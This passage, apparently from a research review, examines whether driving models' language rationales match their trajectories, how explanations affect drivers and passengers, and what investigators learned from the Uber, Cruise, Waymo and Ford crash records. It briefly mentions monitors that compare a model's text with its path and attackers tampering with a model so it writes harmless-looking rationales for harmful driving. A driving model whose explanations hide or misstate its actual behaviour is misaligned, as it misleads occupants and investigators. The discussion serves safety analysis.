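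Seven of the 26 trajectories that didn't match the model's text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. The best monitor flagged seven of these nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. An alarm doesn't show whether the text or the path is wrong, so a car that switched to the maneuver in the text after every alarm could make things worse.

Speed is a further obstacle because Alpamayo plans ten times a second. One of the better judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, needed 3.75 seconds per comparison. The only language-based judge that nearly kept up took about 0.1 seconds and raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. The monitor also needs a detailed map and depends on someone first removing the unreliable rationales, which people did by hand in this study. Attackers might tamper with a model so that it writes harmless-looking rationales for harmful driving.

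After a crash, investigators have time to check the rationale against the video. A mismatch would give them a good place to start. A match would be weaker evidence, because the text and the path may both have followed from the same instruction or image. To find out whether the rationale contributed to the crash, they would have to replay the event with a different rationale.

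## Whether explanations help drivers, passengers and engineers

Even a rationale that determines how the car drives may not help the person who reads it. They may misunderstand it, already know its content or get it too late. Researchers who test explanations on people often ask participants how much they trust the car or how comfortable they feel. They less often check whether participants can predict the car's next action, take over in time or find a fault.

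### Why more trust does not mean more understanding

Trust can rise for good or bad reasons. In a hypothetical example, a driver supervises a car through 100 scenes, and the car will mishandle 10 of them unless the driver steps in.

| | Driver steps in, 10 dangerous scenes | Driver steps in, 90 safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 18 |
| Reassuring explanation | 5 | 5 |
| Informative explanation | 9 | 9 |

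The driver steps in less often overall with either explanation, so a questionnaire would probably record more trust in both cases. But the reassuring explanation only makes the driver more reluctant to intervene, and the driver misses five dangerous scenes instead of two. The informative one makes the driver better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. Unlike a trust rating, questions about what the car will do next can distinguish these two effects. In the larger CW-Net study, explanations helped least on those questions.

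Research outside driving gives some reason to expect that explanations will reassure people without helping them judge the system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on a system simply because it gave explanations, which they took as a general sign of competence without judging each one's content. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on question answering rather than driving, reviews research in which explanations improved people's decisions by showing where and why the system might fail. In the earlier studies of cars that *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reviews, explanations did not reliably raise trust.

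### Showing passengers what the car perceives

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed reality to test visual explanations in real vehicles on the road. The display showed what the car perceived, what it attended to, or both, either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing the car's perception improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reasons for the driving. They also found that an estimate of traffic risk could control when the display appears, which would help passengers who feel overwhelmed.

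A display of what the car perceives does not explain its decisions. In the Motional case, such a display would have shown the cyclist whom the planner ignored, and would probably have made the safety driver more confident just when they needed to be cautious.

Tests on real roads are still unusual. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) note in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* that earlier research relied largely on surveys, simulators and staged automation, often with too many technology enthusiasts among the participants. Their own field studies involved 144 people and autonomous vehicles in real traffic, but they used measurements such as brain activity, heartbeat and voice to infer participants' emotions, not to test their understanding.

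### Vague and specific explanations

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, asked how much detail passengers should hear when the car's perception makes mistakes. Thirty-nine people wore a virtual-reality headset for three simulated rides of about four minutes each. On one ride the spoken explanations were vague, calling both cars and bicycles "vehicle" and traffic lights "traffic sign". On the other two they were specific, which exposed the perception errors. The car drove correctly every time. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

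| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors increased anxiety and button presses. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the difference between the scores (4.89 and 4.93) was not significant.

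The vague explanations are more worrying than their scores suggest because they can hide errors from passengers. The system once classified a green light as switched off. An announcement that the car is moving "because of the traffic sign" would sound the same with or without that error, so passengers would presumably feel just as safe in a car that made the error constantly. Hiding an error does no harm if the system has only called a van a bus, but confusion about traffic lights could eventually affect the driving.

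### Explanations that contain errors

In an online experiment with 232 people, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024, *What Did My Car Say?*) varied a car's explanations but kept its driving identical, correct and lawful. Each participant watched nine simulated scenarios in three versions. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it said so in the correct version, named a cyclist instead in the second, and in the third also announced the wrong action, such as merging right. Ratings were on a scale from 0 to 10.

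| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would let the car drive | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The drop in confidence was reasonable if participants assumed that the explanations were faithful, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising because the driving never changed. A car that brakes for a pedestrian and reports a cyclist may have misclassified the pedestrian, and the same mistake could affect its driving elsewhere. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the error is little evidence about the driving. Participants couldn't tell from the videos whether the error came from the driving system or from a separate program.

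The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show that correct explanations are better than none. It also tested only errors that participants could see. If a car brakes for a shadow and the explanation names a pedestrian who really is there, the explanation is unfaithful, but participants would have rated it as correct.

### Overtrust and false reassurance

Hardin (2026) argues in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that talking assistants in cars create this problem by design. Many appear to speak for the car, but the assistant may be a separate program that only observes the driving from outside. Wayve's LINGO-1 is one of Hardin's examples. The paper reports no experiment, and Hardin notes that nobody has studied how occupants react when they learn that the assistant is separate from the driving system. In one earlier study, giving the driving and entertainment systems different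 voices made no significant difference to trust.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car that sometimes announced events and sometimes stayed silent. Several participants took an announcement as proof that the car had noticed something, and one complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". But the announcements were recordings that a program played at scripted moments, so they didn't show that the car had detected anything. Average trust was almost the same whether the car announced everything (4.95 out of 7) or only some events (4.96), which counts against the idea that more announcements automatically increase trust.

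Evidence on overreliance is mixed. Hardin cites a review in which assistants with human features made drivers rely too much on automation. But *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that well-designed explanations helped drivers judge the car's behaviour accurately as well as trust it more. Motional's safety driver also became more careful after seeing that the cyclist score never rose. The risk of overtrust therefore seems to depend on whether an explanation can show that the car is wrong, as a concept score sometimes can, unlike an announcement that sounds the same in every case.

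### Distraction

*When2Talk* mainly tested whether a car should talk less. One policy announced all six kinds of event immediately. The other announced an event at once, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on the event and on whether the passenger was using a phone. The quieter policy reduced ratings of interruption from 3.71 to 2.14, but it also reduced ratings of usefulness from 4.51 to 3.71. Usefulness fell most when the car said nothing about a pedestrian crossing ahead, even though the passengers were watching the road and could see the pedestrian.

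For drivers, distraction can affect safety as well as comfort. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 39 people drive in a simulator with a spoken assistant. While they were steering the car themselves, the assistant warned them eight seconds before each hazard. It described the hazard, its consequence (such as a blocked lane), or both. Drivers began to steer after an average of 6.15 seconds when they heard both and 4.67 seconds when they heard only the consequence. The difference is statistically significant, though Wang gives a *p*-value of 0.006 for the overall test and the reported test statistic implies a weaker result, about 0.017. Braking times did not differ significantly, and nobody crashed.

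The delay may come from the time it takes to hear the longer message. In Wang's example, the full message is six words longer than the short one, which adds about two seconds of speech. Yet 21 of the 39 drivers ranked the assistant with the fuller messages first, and only four chose the one that gave consequences alone.

An older experiment by Koo and colleagues found the opposite preference. As Kaufman and colleagues summarize it, people drove more safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites the same experiment as evidence that constant explanations can overload drivers. The two experiments differ on how much information is best, but both suggest that designers shouldn't decide by asking drivers what they prefer.

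A better rule might be to explain only what the driver has missed. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose using eye tracking to detect this. Explaining that the car is slowing for a pedestrian is redundant if the driver has already seen the pedestrian, but could prevent a dangerous override if not. The proposal is sensible but would need testing, because people can look at something without taking it in.

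### Reading time and reaction time

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about drivers taking over from automation. Takeover time here is the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

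People read about four words a second and speak two or three. "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" therefore takes nearly two seconds to read and about three to hear.

In the earlier example, the car is 40 metres behind a slower van and closing at 10 metres per second, so it would hit the van in four seconds. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the driver has to start braking within 3.4 seconds, when the gap is about six metres. An average takeover takes 2.7 seconds, which leaves 0.7 seconds to read two or three words. A driver who read the whole sentence about the pedestrian before responding would hit the van before braking.

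Whether an explanation helps a driver depends on the takeover time. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, which would leave time for a short sentence. But those drivers were probably already watching the road and needed an explanation less. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers that weren't urgent, and notes that a fast takeover isn't necessarily a safe one.

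A car that knows in advance that it will need the driver can give more warning. Liang and colleagues calculate from the warning times recommended in various studies that drivers need about six seconds on average after taking over, on top of the 2.65 seconds it takes to do so. A seven-second warning, which is common in this research, therefore leaves no time for an explanation, while a 15-second warning leaves about six seconds. An explanation might also save time by helping the driver understand the scene. In *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations*, 82 people took over in urgent simulated situations, and explanations on two types of display worked better than explanations on one. This doesn't show that any of the explanations works better than a plain alarm, because the result compares them only with each other.

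People want explanations in some situations that leave little time to use them. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving clips, and near-crashes were among the situations where people wanted one. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* describes a study in which drivers preferred to hear the explanation before the car acted. A car can explain in advance how it will respond to roadworks ahead, but it can't do so when a child runs out between parked cars.

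### Uses that leave enough time

A passenger in a robotaxi doesn't have to take over, so an explanation can come late. In *When2Talk*, waiting 20 seconds to mention a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival made the message seem more appropriate and did not significantly reduce its usefulness. Passengers who distrusted automated cars from the start were less happy with delays and silence, so a car might let passengers choose whether and when they get these messages.

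Explanations matter especially to passengers who can't see the road. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports interviews in which blind and low-vision people described trusting others as part of their daily lives. The paper warns that a single unexplained manoeuvre could damage their confidence in the whole vehicle, because there is no driver to blame. These passengers also can't check an explanation against the view outside, so they would have little protection against a plausible but false one.

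Supervising drivers can also learn from explanations between events, as Motional's safety driver did. Engineers reviewing a test drive and investigators reviewing a crash are not limited by reaction time.

Experts whom Wang interviewed feared that, in later reviews, carmakers would use explanations to escape liability by claiming that the driver had known what the car was doing. Even if a log shows that a message appeared two seconds before a crash, the driver may not have had time to read it.

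### Whether explanations help people find faults

There is very little evidence on whether explanations help people find faults. *ACTER* (2024) showed people simulated highway crashes along with counterfactual explanations, which described how different earlier actions could have avoided the crash. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. Professionals might do better, since they know what kinds of fault to look for.

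No published experiment appears to have had working engineers or crash investigators look for real faults in a driving system with and without explanations. The Motional employees in the CW-Net study only had to choose between two given reasons, which is much easier than finding a fault nobody has suggested. The other evidence is individual discoveries, such as the unused rear camera in iPad. Researchers made these discoveries while demonstrating their own methods, so nobody knows how long an engineer with ordinary logs would have taken, or how often the same methods lead to a wrong diagnosis. Atakishiyev and colleagues similarly write that researchers have not rigorously explored the benefits and consequences of explanations for safety in general.

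Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a planner and give all the engineers the same recordings and logs. Some would also get faithful explanations, and others plausible but false ones. The researchers would then count the faults found, hours spent and wrong diagnoses. Motional's cyclist fault would make a good test case, because checking the planner's inputs is enough to find it. If engineers with a concept display took longer to make that check, the display would have distracted them from the fault.

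## What investigators could establish after four incidents

Without such an experiment, real investigations give the best idea of what people can learn from a driving system's records. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of serious accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't assign blame. NHTSA looks for defects that call for a recall.

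### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with a modular stack, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the recorded data and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the resulting timeline:

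| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stays where it is | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above | No |
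| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | No |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays where it is | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Fully |

The system used an object's label to predict its movement. It usually assigned an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle the goal of travelling along its lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was. The prediction also took account of the object's earlier positions, but the system discarded these whenever the label changed.

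The system therefore kept restarting its history of a woman it had been detecting for several seconds. At 3.9 seconds, for example, it had 0.3 seconds of history for the supposed vehicle. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 40 centimetres in that time, which is little evidence that they are crossing a road.

The design also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system could still have predicted the woman's path from her speed if it had continuously labeled her as a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

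These predictions explain why the braking came too late. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around an unknown object, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds.

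The system then did nothing for another second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The delay probably made the impact worse, but the late prediction had already made stopping in time impossible.

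Investigators could also tell from the log that the car slowed from 45 to 43 mph between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. Without the log, the slowing could be mistaken for a reaction to the woman. The car already had a plan to slow for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. The company told the NTSB that this version recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The newer version also kept an object's history when its label changed. Because it also labeled the pedestrian correctly, the test can't show whether keeping the history would have been enough by itself. Replaying the data through the old software, changed only to keep the history, would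 have settled that question.

The timeline doesn't explain why the labels were wrong. According to the NTSB, the system didn't label the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not consider jaywalking. But the same report says the system took crosswalks into account when it assigned a goal, after it had chosen a label. The lack of a crosswalk could explain why a pedestrian would have had no goal, but it hardly explains why the system classified a person with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next.

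Several causes lay outside the software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because of visual distraction by a cell phone. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for a long time, then up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

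The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks and supervising its operators poorly, Arizona for its weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian for crossing while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. None of these findings depended on interpreting the driving software.

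### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

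Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which came with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The public version of that analysis is heavily redacted in places. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into a single timeline and draws safety lessons, which were outside the scope of both.

The recorded data show several missed chances to react before the impact. The woman had first walked across the Cruise car's lane. The car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The log contained this warning, but the planner couldn't use it because the system didn't account for possible collisions between two other road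 users.

The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car lost track of her 0.9 seconds later, and after that it recognized her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

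The collision detector then labeled the crash a side impact. That label contributed to the decision to pull over, a maneuver Cruise had designed to reach a safe stopping place after a crash. Exponent could partly explain the error. The detector relied on object tracks from just before the impact, when the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, so the system misjudged where she was.

This goes further than the Tempe timeline because it connects the wrong label to the information it was based on. It still doesn't explain why the tracking failed while the woman was in front of the car, or why the system briefly detected her legs during the dragging but neither classified nor tracked them, even though a side camera had them in view throughout. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so apparently every part worked as built but the design could not handle the situation.

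A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. To separate the two causes, engineers could have replayed the event once with the impact label corrected and once with the map corrected. If the car had still pulled over with the right label, improving the collision detector would not have been enough to fix the problem.

The record of why the car stopped again is also easy to misread. The woman's body resisted the movement, one wheel began to spin, and the system responded to the wheel slip by slowing to a halt, without ever recognizing that someone was trapped. Without the wheel slip, it could have dragged her for up to 100 feet. An explanation that the car stopped because of wheel slip would be faithful but would give investigators no reason to look under the car.

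Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison partway through its account. Exponent compares the car with a human driver when it notes that a human could not have reacted as fast as the car might have, but it judges the car's failure to anticipate the first collision by what immature software can do. The objection is reasonable, although Exponent also concedes that an attentive human would not have driven on after such an impact.

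The redactions hide some of the evidence needed to settle this, such as the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her, which bears on how predictable that collision was. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public. Koopman also had to assume that the hidden passages don't contradict the visible ones.

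What people could conclude depended heavily on which part of the recording they received. Within three minutes, the car had sent Cruise's remote assistance center a 14-second video of the collision that left out the dragging. Anyone relying on that video would have concluded that the car had hit a woman thrown into its path and stopped. Remote workers had also connected live while the car was still moving, yet Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company included it only in its report of 2 November, along with a recall of 950 vehicles.

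### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's robotaxis began passing stopped school buses more often in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. In December the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles and explained the problem in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

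According to this report, the cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo's update, installed between 5 and 17 November, stopped the cars from prioritizing this feature over waiting for the bus.

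Engineers could test this explanation by replaying the same encounters with the old prediction method, or with the feature switched off. Waymo states that it validated the update before installing it, but the recall report gives no results. The timing fits the explanation, since the first known incident was on 22 September, soon after the August release had reached most of the fleet. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November.

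Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These reports were an early sign that the update might not be enough. Because Waymo installed the update gradually, an investigator would need to know which version each car was running.

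On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside passed a school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

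Investigators can locate the error much more precisely from the exchange than from a video. From outside, the car appeared to stop for the bus and then drive off too soon, as in the autumn incidents. The exchange shows that the car stopped correctly and moved off after receiving a wrong answer. Investigators could test whether the answer was the cause by replaying the event with "Yes" instead. If the car then stayed where it was, the worker's reply had caused it to move. If it still drove on, the cause was probably elsewhere, perhaps in the feature that Waymo thought it had repaired.

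But the exchange doesn't show why the worker said no. The question combines two, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean that the worker doubted either one. The worker may also have had a poor view of the bus, or seen another car drive past it and assumed the bus had finished loading. The exchange also doesn't show why the system needed to ask about a bus with flashing red lights in clear daylight. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

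NHTSA had already asked for much of the information needed to answer these questions. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to supply video of each incident and of any remote assistance, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also requested a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. If the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of any other perception or planning factors that had influenced the decision.

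On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

These incidents show that the update didn't end the problem, but the fact that most incidents came after it is weak evidence about how much it helped. About eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, while the following year contained roughly 35 school weeks. If NHTSA's count covers that whole year, more than half the incidents could fall after the update even if the weekly number had dropped by three quarters. Growth in Waymo's driving would also raise the later figure. A fair comparison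 would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, and NHTSA asked Waymo in 2025 how many times each car had encountered one.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March. This doesn't show that its cars have stopped passing school buses illegally, because a car can do so without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known incident.

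The January case suggests one reason an apparently sound repair might fail. Waymo's explanation may be correct for the autumn incidents but not cover a car that drives on because of a remote worker's answer. The two kinds of incident look alike on video, so investigators have to sort them by cause before they can tell whether a repair worked.

### Ford in San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

The two Ford crashes involved driver assistance, not autonomous driving. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, one hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other hit a stationary car at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering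 by the driver or the system before the impact.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) combines several partial records. The San Antonio records include where the driver looked during the last five seconds and a log of speed, driving modes and hands-off alerts that stops about five and a half minutes before the crash. The Philadelphia records include data from the BlueCruise module, an image from the driver-facing camera, and road images taken once per second. A car travelling at 72.4 mph covers about 32 metres between images.

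These records supported fairly firm conclusions about the drivers. In San Antonio, the car's infotainment screen distracted the driver, who also relied too much on the automation. For the Philadelphia incident, the NTSB cites a combination of impairment, speeding and inattention, and considers cell phone use likely. The NTSB does not establish how much each factor contributed.

The NTSB is less specific about why the cars didn't brake. It concludes that both situations were probably beyond what their collision avoidance systems could handle, because they involved stationary vehicles, high speed and darkness. In both cases, the vehicle ahead of the Ford had also swerved out of the lane moments earlier. This explanation relies on the general limits of the technology, whereas the Tempe timeline shows what the system predicted the woman would do at each moment.

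When the recordings were not enough, investigators could test the driver monitoring system in another car. They had a driver hold a phone upright in the line of sight to the road, and the system did not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver could therefore have used a phone in that position without triggering a warning. They also found that a brief look at the road reset the timer for distraction alerts, which would explain how the San Antonio driver could keep looking away.

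This kind of test doesn't require access to a system's inner workings, so it would also work on an opaque neural network. It is best for faults that appear reliably under simple conditions. A phone in front of the driver's eyes is easy to reproduce. A stationary car coming into view while the test car travels at 70 mph is harder, and small changes in light or timing may change how the test car responds.

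The NTSB found that, without federal requirements to record data from partial automation, critical information remains inconsistent and often inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers. Ford's remote data collection did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, which can delay Ford's learning of a crash.

### Finding the faulty step and explaining it

| Case | Most useful record | What it located | What it left unexplained |
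|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Labels and predicted paths over time | Lost tracking history, late prediction, delayed braking | Why the labels were wrong and kept changing |
| Cruise | Object tracks, impact label, video | Wrong impact label before the pullover | Why tracking of the woman failed |
| Waymo, January 2026 | Question to the remote worker and the answer | Wrong answer before the car drove on | Why the system asked and why the worker said no |
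| Ford | Driver's gaze, driving mode, speed, images | Driver inattention, no braking | How much each factor contributed in Philadelphia |

Readable records were very good for locating faults. In Tempe, investigators could use them to tell apart a labeling error, a bad prediction rule and a bad braking rule, which they could not have done from video of the crash. The records were less useful for explaining the labels. A log of labels contains the classifier's output, so someone who wants to know how the classifier arrived at "vehicle" has to examine the classifier.

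Engineers could have run a counterfactual test on the recorded lidar data from the Tempe crash by deleting the points that came from the bicycle. If the label had then settled on "pedestrian", the bicycle's shape would have been a likely cause of the changing labels. If the label had kept changing, they could have tested other explanations, such as too few lidar points at long range. Researchers use the same kinds of test on end-to-end models. Modular stacks still need these tests, but they are easier to run because engineers can watch a single label instead of a whole trajectory.

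However, a company can sometimes make a system safer without explaining the label. Uber's new rule kept an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so a wrong label would do less harm, whatever its cause. Koopman similarly recommends that a car wait for remote assistance after a collision before it moves. Waiting would have protected the woman in San Francisco even if the collision detector had made the same mistake.

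Engineers need a fuller explanation when a repair targets only one cause of a failure, as Waymo's did in the school-bus case. That repair would work only if no other important cause led the car to pass a bus. A rule that kept the car stationary whenever its own sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever a remote worker answered, would cover more cases. But it would fail if the sensors missed the arm, and it could leave the car stuck if they mistook something else for one. To choose between such rules, engineers need to know how often each error occurs.

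### Official investigations of end-to-end systems

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the obvious system for testing what investigators can establish about an end-to-end model in ordinary traffic. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions an NHTSA investigation into Tesla's self-driving technology that followed 58 incident reports. The agency's earlier case on unexpected braking began with Tesla's older software, so it is not a good guide.

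Much of an investigation would be the same for any design. Video, speed, braking commands and the driver's gaze can show what the car did and whether the driver was paying attention. In Tempe, this evidence would have been enough to show that the operator was distracted, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. Regulators can also count violations before and after a software update if they know how much each version drove.

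Establishing why the model chose its path is harder. If an end-to-end model had been driving in Tempe, a log of its trajectories might have shown that it planned to continue straight ahead until about a second before the crash. Investigators could not have told from this log whether the model had failed to detect the woman, or had detected her and wrongly predicted that she would stay out of the way. Those faults would need different repairs, and investigators could tell them apart using Uber's table.

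Predicted paths for other road users, which NHTSA requested from Waymo, might not show why a driving model chose its own path. A model like PARA-Drive can supply these predictions, but its planner doesn't need them to choose a path.

Investigators could get stronger evidence by replaying the drive with the pedestrian removed from every camera view. If the trajectory stayed the same until the last second, the planner had not been responding to the pedestrian before then. If the trajectory changed earlier, the planner had responded, but too weakly, and engineers could move the pedestrian closer to the car's lane to find out when the model would have braked. Unlike Uber's table of labels, the replay would directly measure how much the pedestrian affected the plan. It would not show what the model had identified the pedestrian as.

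## Recorded data, replay and investigators' access to it

To replay a drive with the pedestrian removed, investigators need the sensor recordings, the software that was driving and, in practice, the company's cooperation.

### Running the drive again

Suppose a self-driving car has run into the back of a van. An engineer first copies everything the planner received: camera images and lidar scans with their timestamps, the car's speed and steering, the map, the route and any messages from remote staff. The copied data has to start well before the crash because many models carry information over from earlier frames. BeyondSight, for example, stores information about road users over four frames, so a replay that began at the critical frame would start with an empty memory.

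The engineer then runs the unaltered recording through the same code, network weights and settings, preferably on the same type of computer. If the new trajectories match the ones the car logged, the replay has reproduced the decision. Otherwise, any further test would examine a different decision from the one the car made.

An engineer can change one suspected cause, such as a van's recorded speed, and run the software again to see whether the planned trajectory changes. Making a similar change to something irrelevant, such as a car parked across the road, helps check that the planner isn't just reacting to the edit.

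### What can go wrong

A recording may not match what the planner received. The onboard computer can skip frames when it is busy, even if the recorder saved them, and the recorder can lose frames that the planner used. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels six metres during three lost frames from a camera that takes ten per second. Recorders also usually compress video, while the planner may have received uncompressed images, and a small difference can change a close decision.

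A replay can explain the original failure only if the company has kept the old software and a computer that can run it. Running a newer version, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, only tests the repair.

Even identical software can give different results when a recording is replayed. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs. This rarely matters unless two candidate trajectories have almost equal scores. Engineers can account for this variation by repeating the replay. If the car brakes too late in 18 of 20 unaltered runs and 2 of 20 altered ones, the change clearly made a difference, but chance could explain counts of 11 and 8.

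A harder problem is that the recording doesn't change when the software makes a new decision. Suppose the altered software brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car should be two metres behind its recorded position after one second and eight metres behind after two, but the recorded images still show the van closer than it would have been. Replay is therefore reliable for the first changed decision but not for what follows. To find out whether the car would have avoided the crash, engineers need a simulator that generates new sensor data and predicts how other people would have reacted.

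NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists an open case from January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A replay could show when the planner first responded to the child, but not whether the child would have stepped out in front of a slower car.

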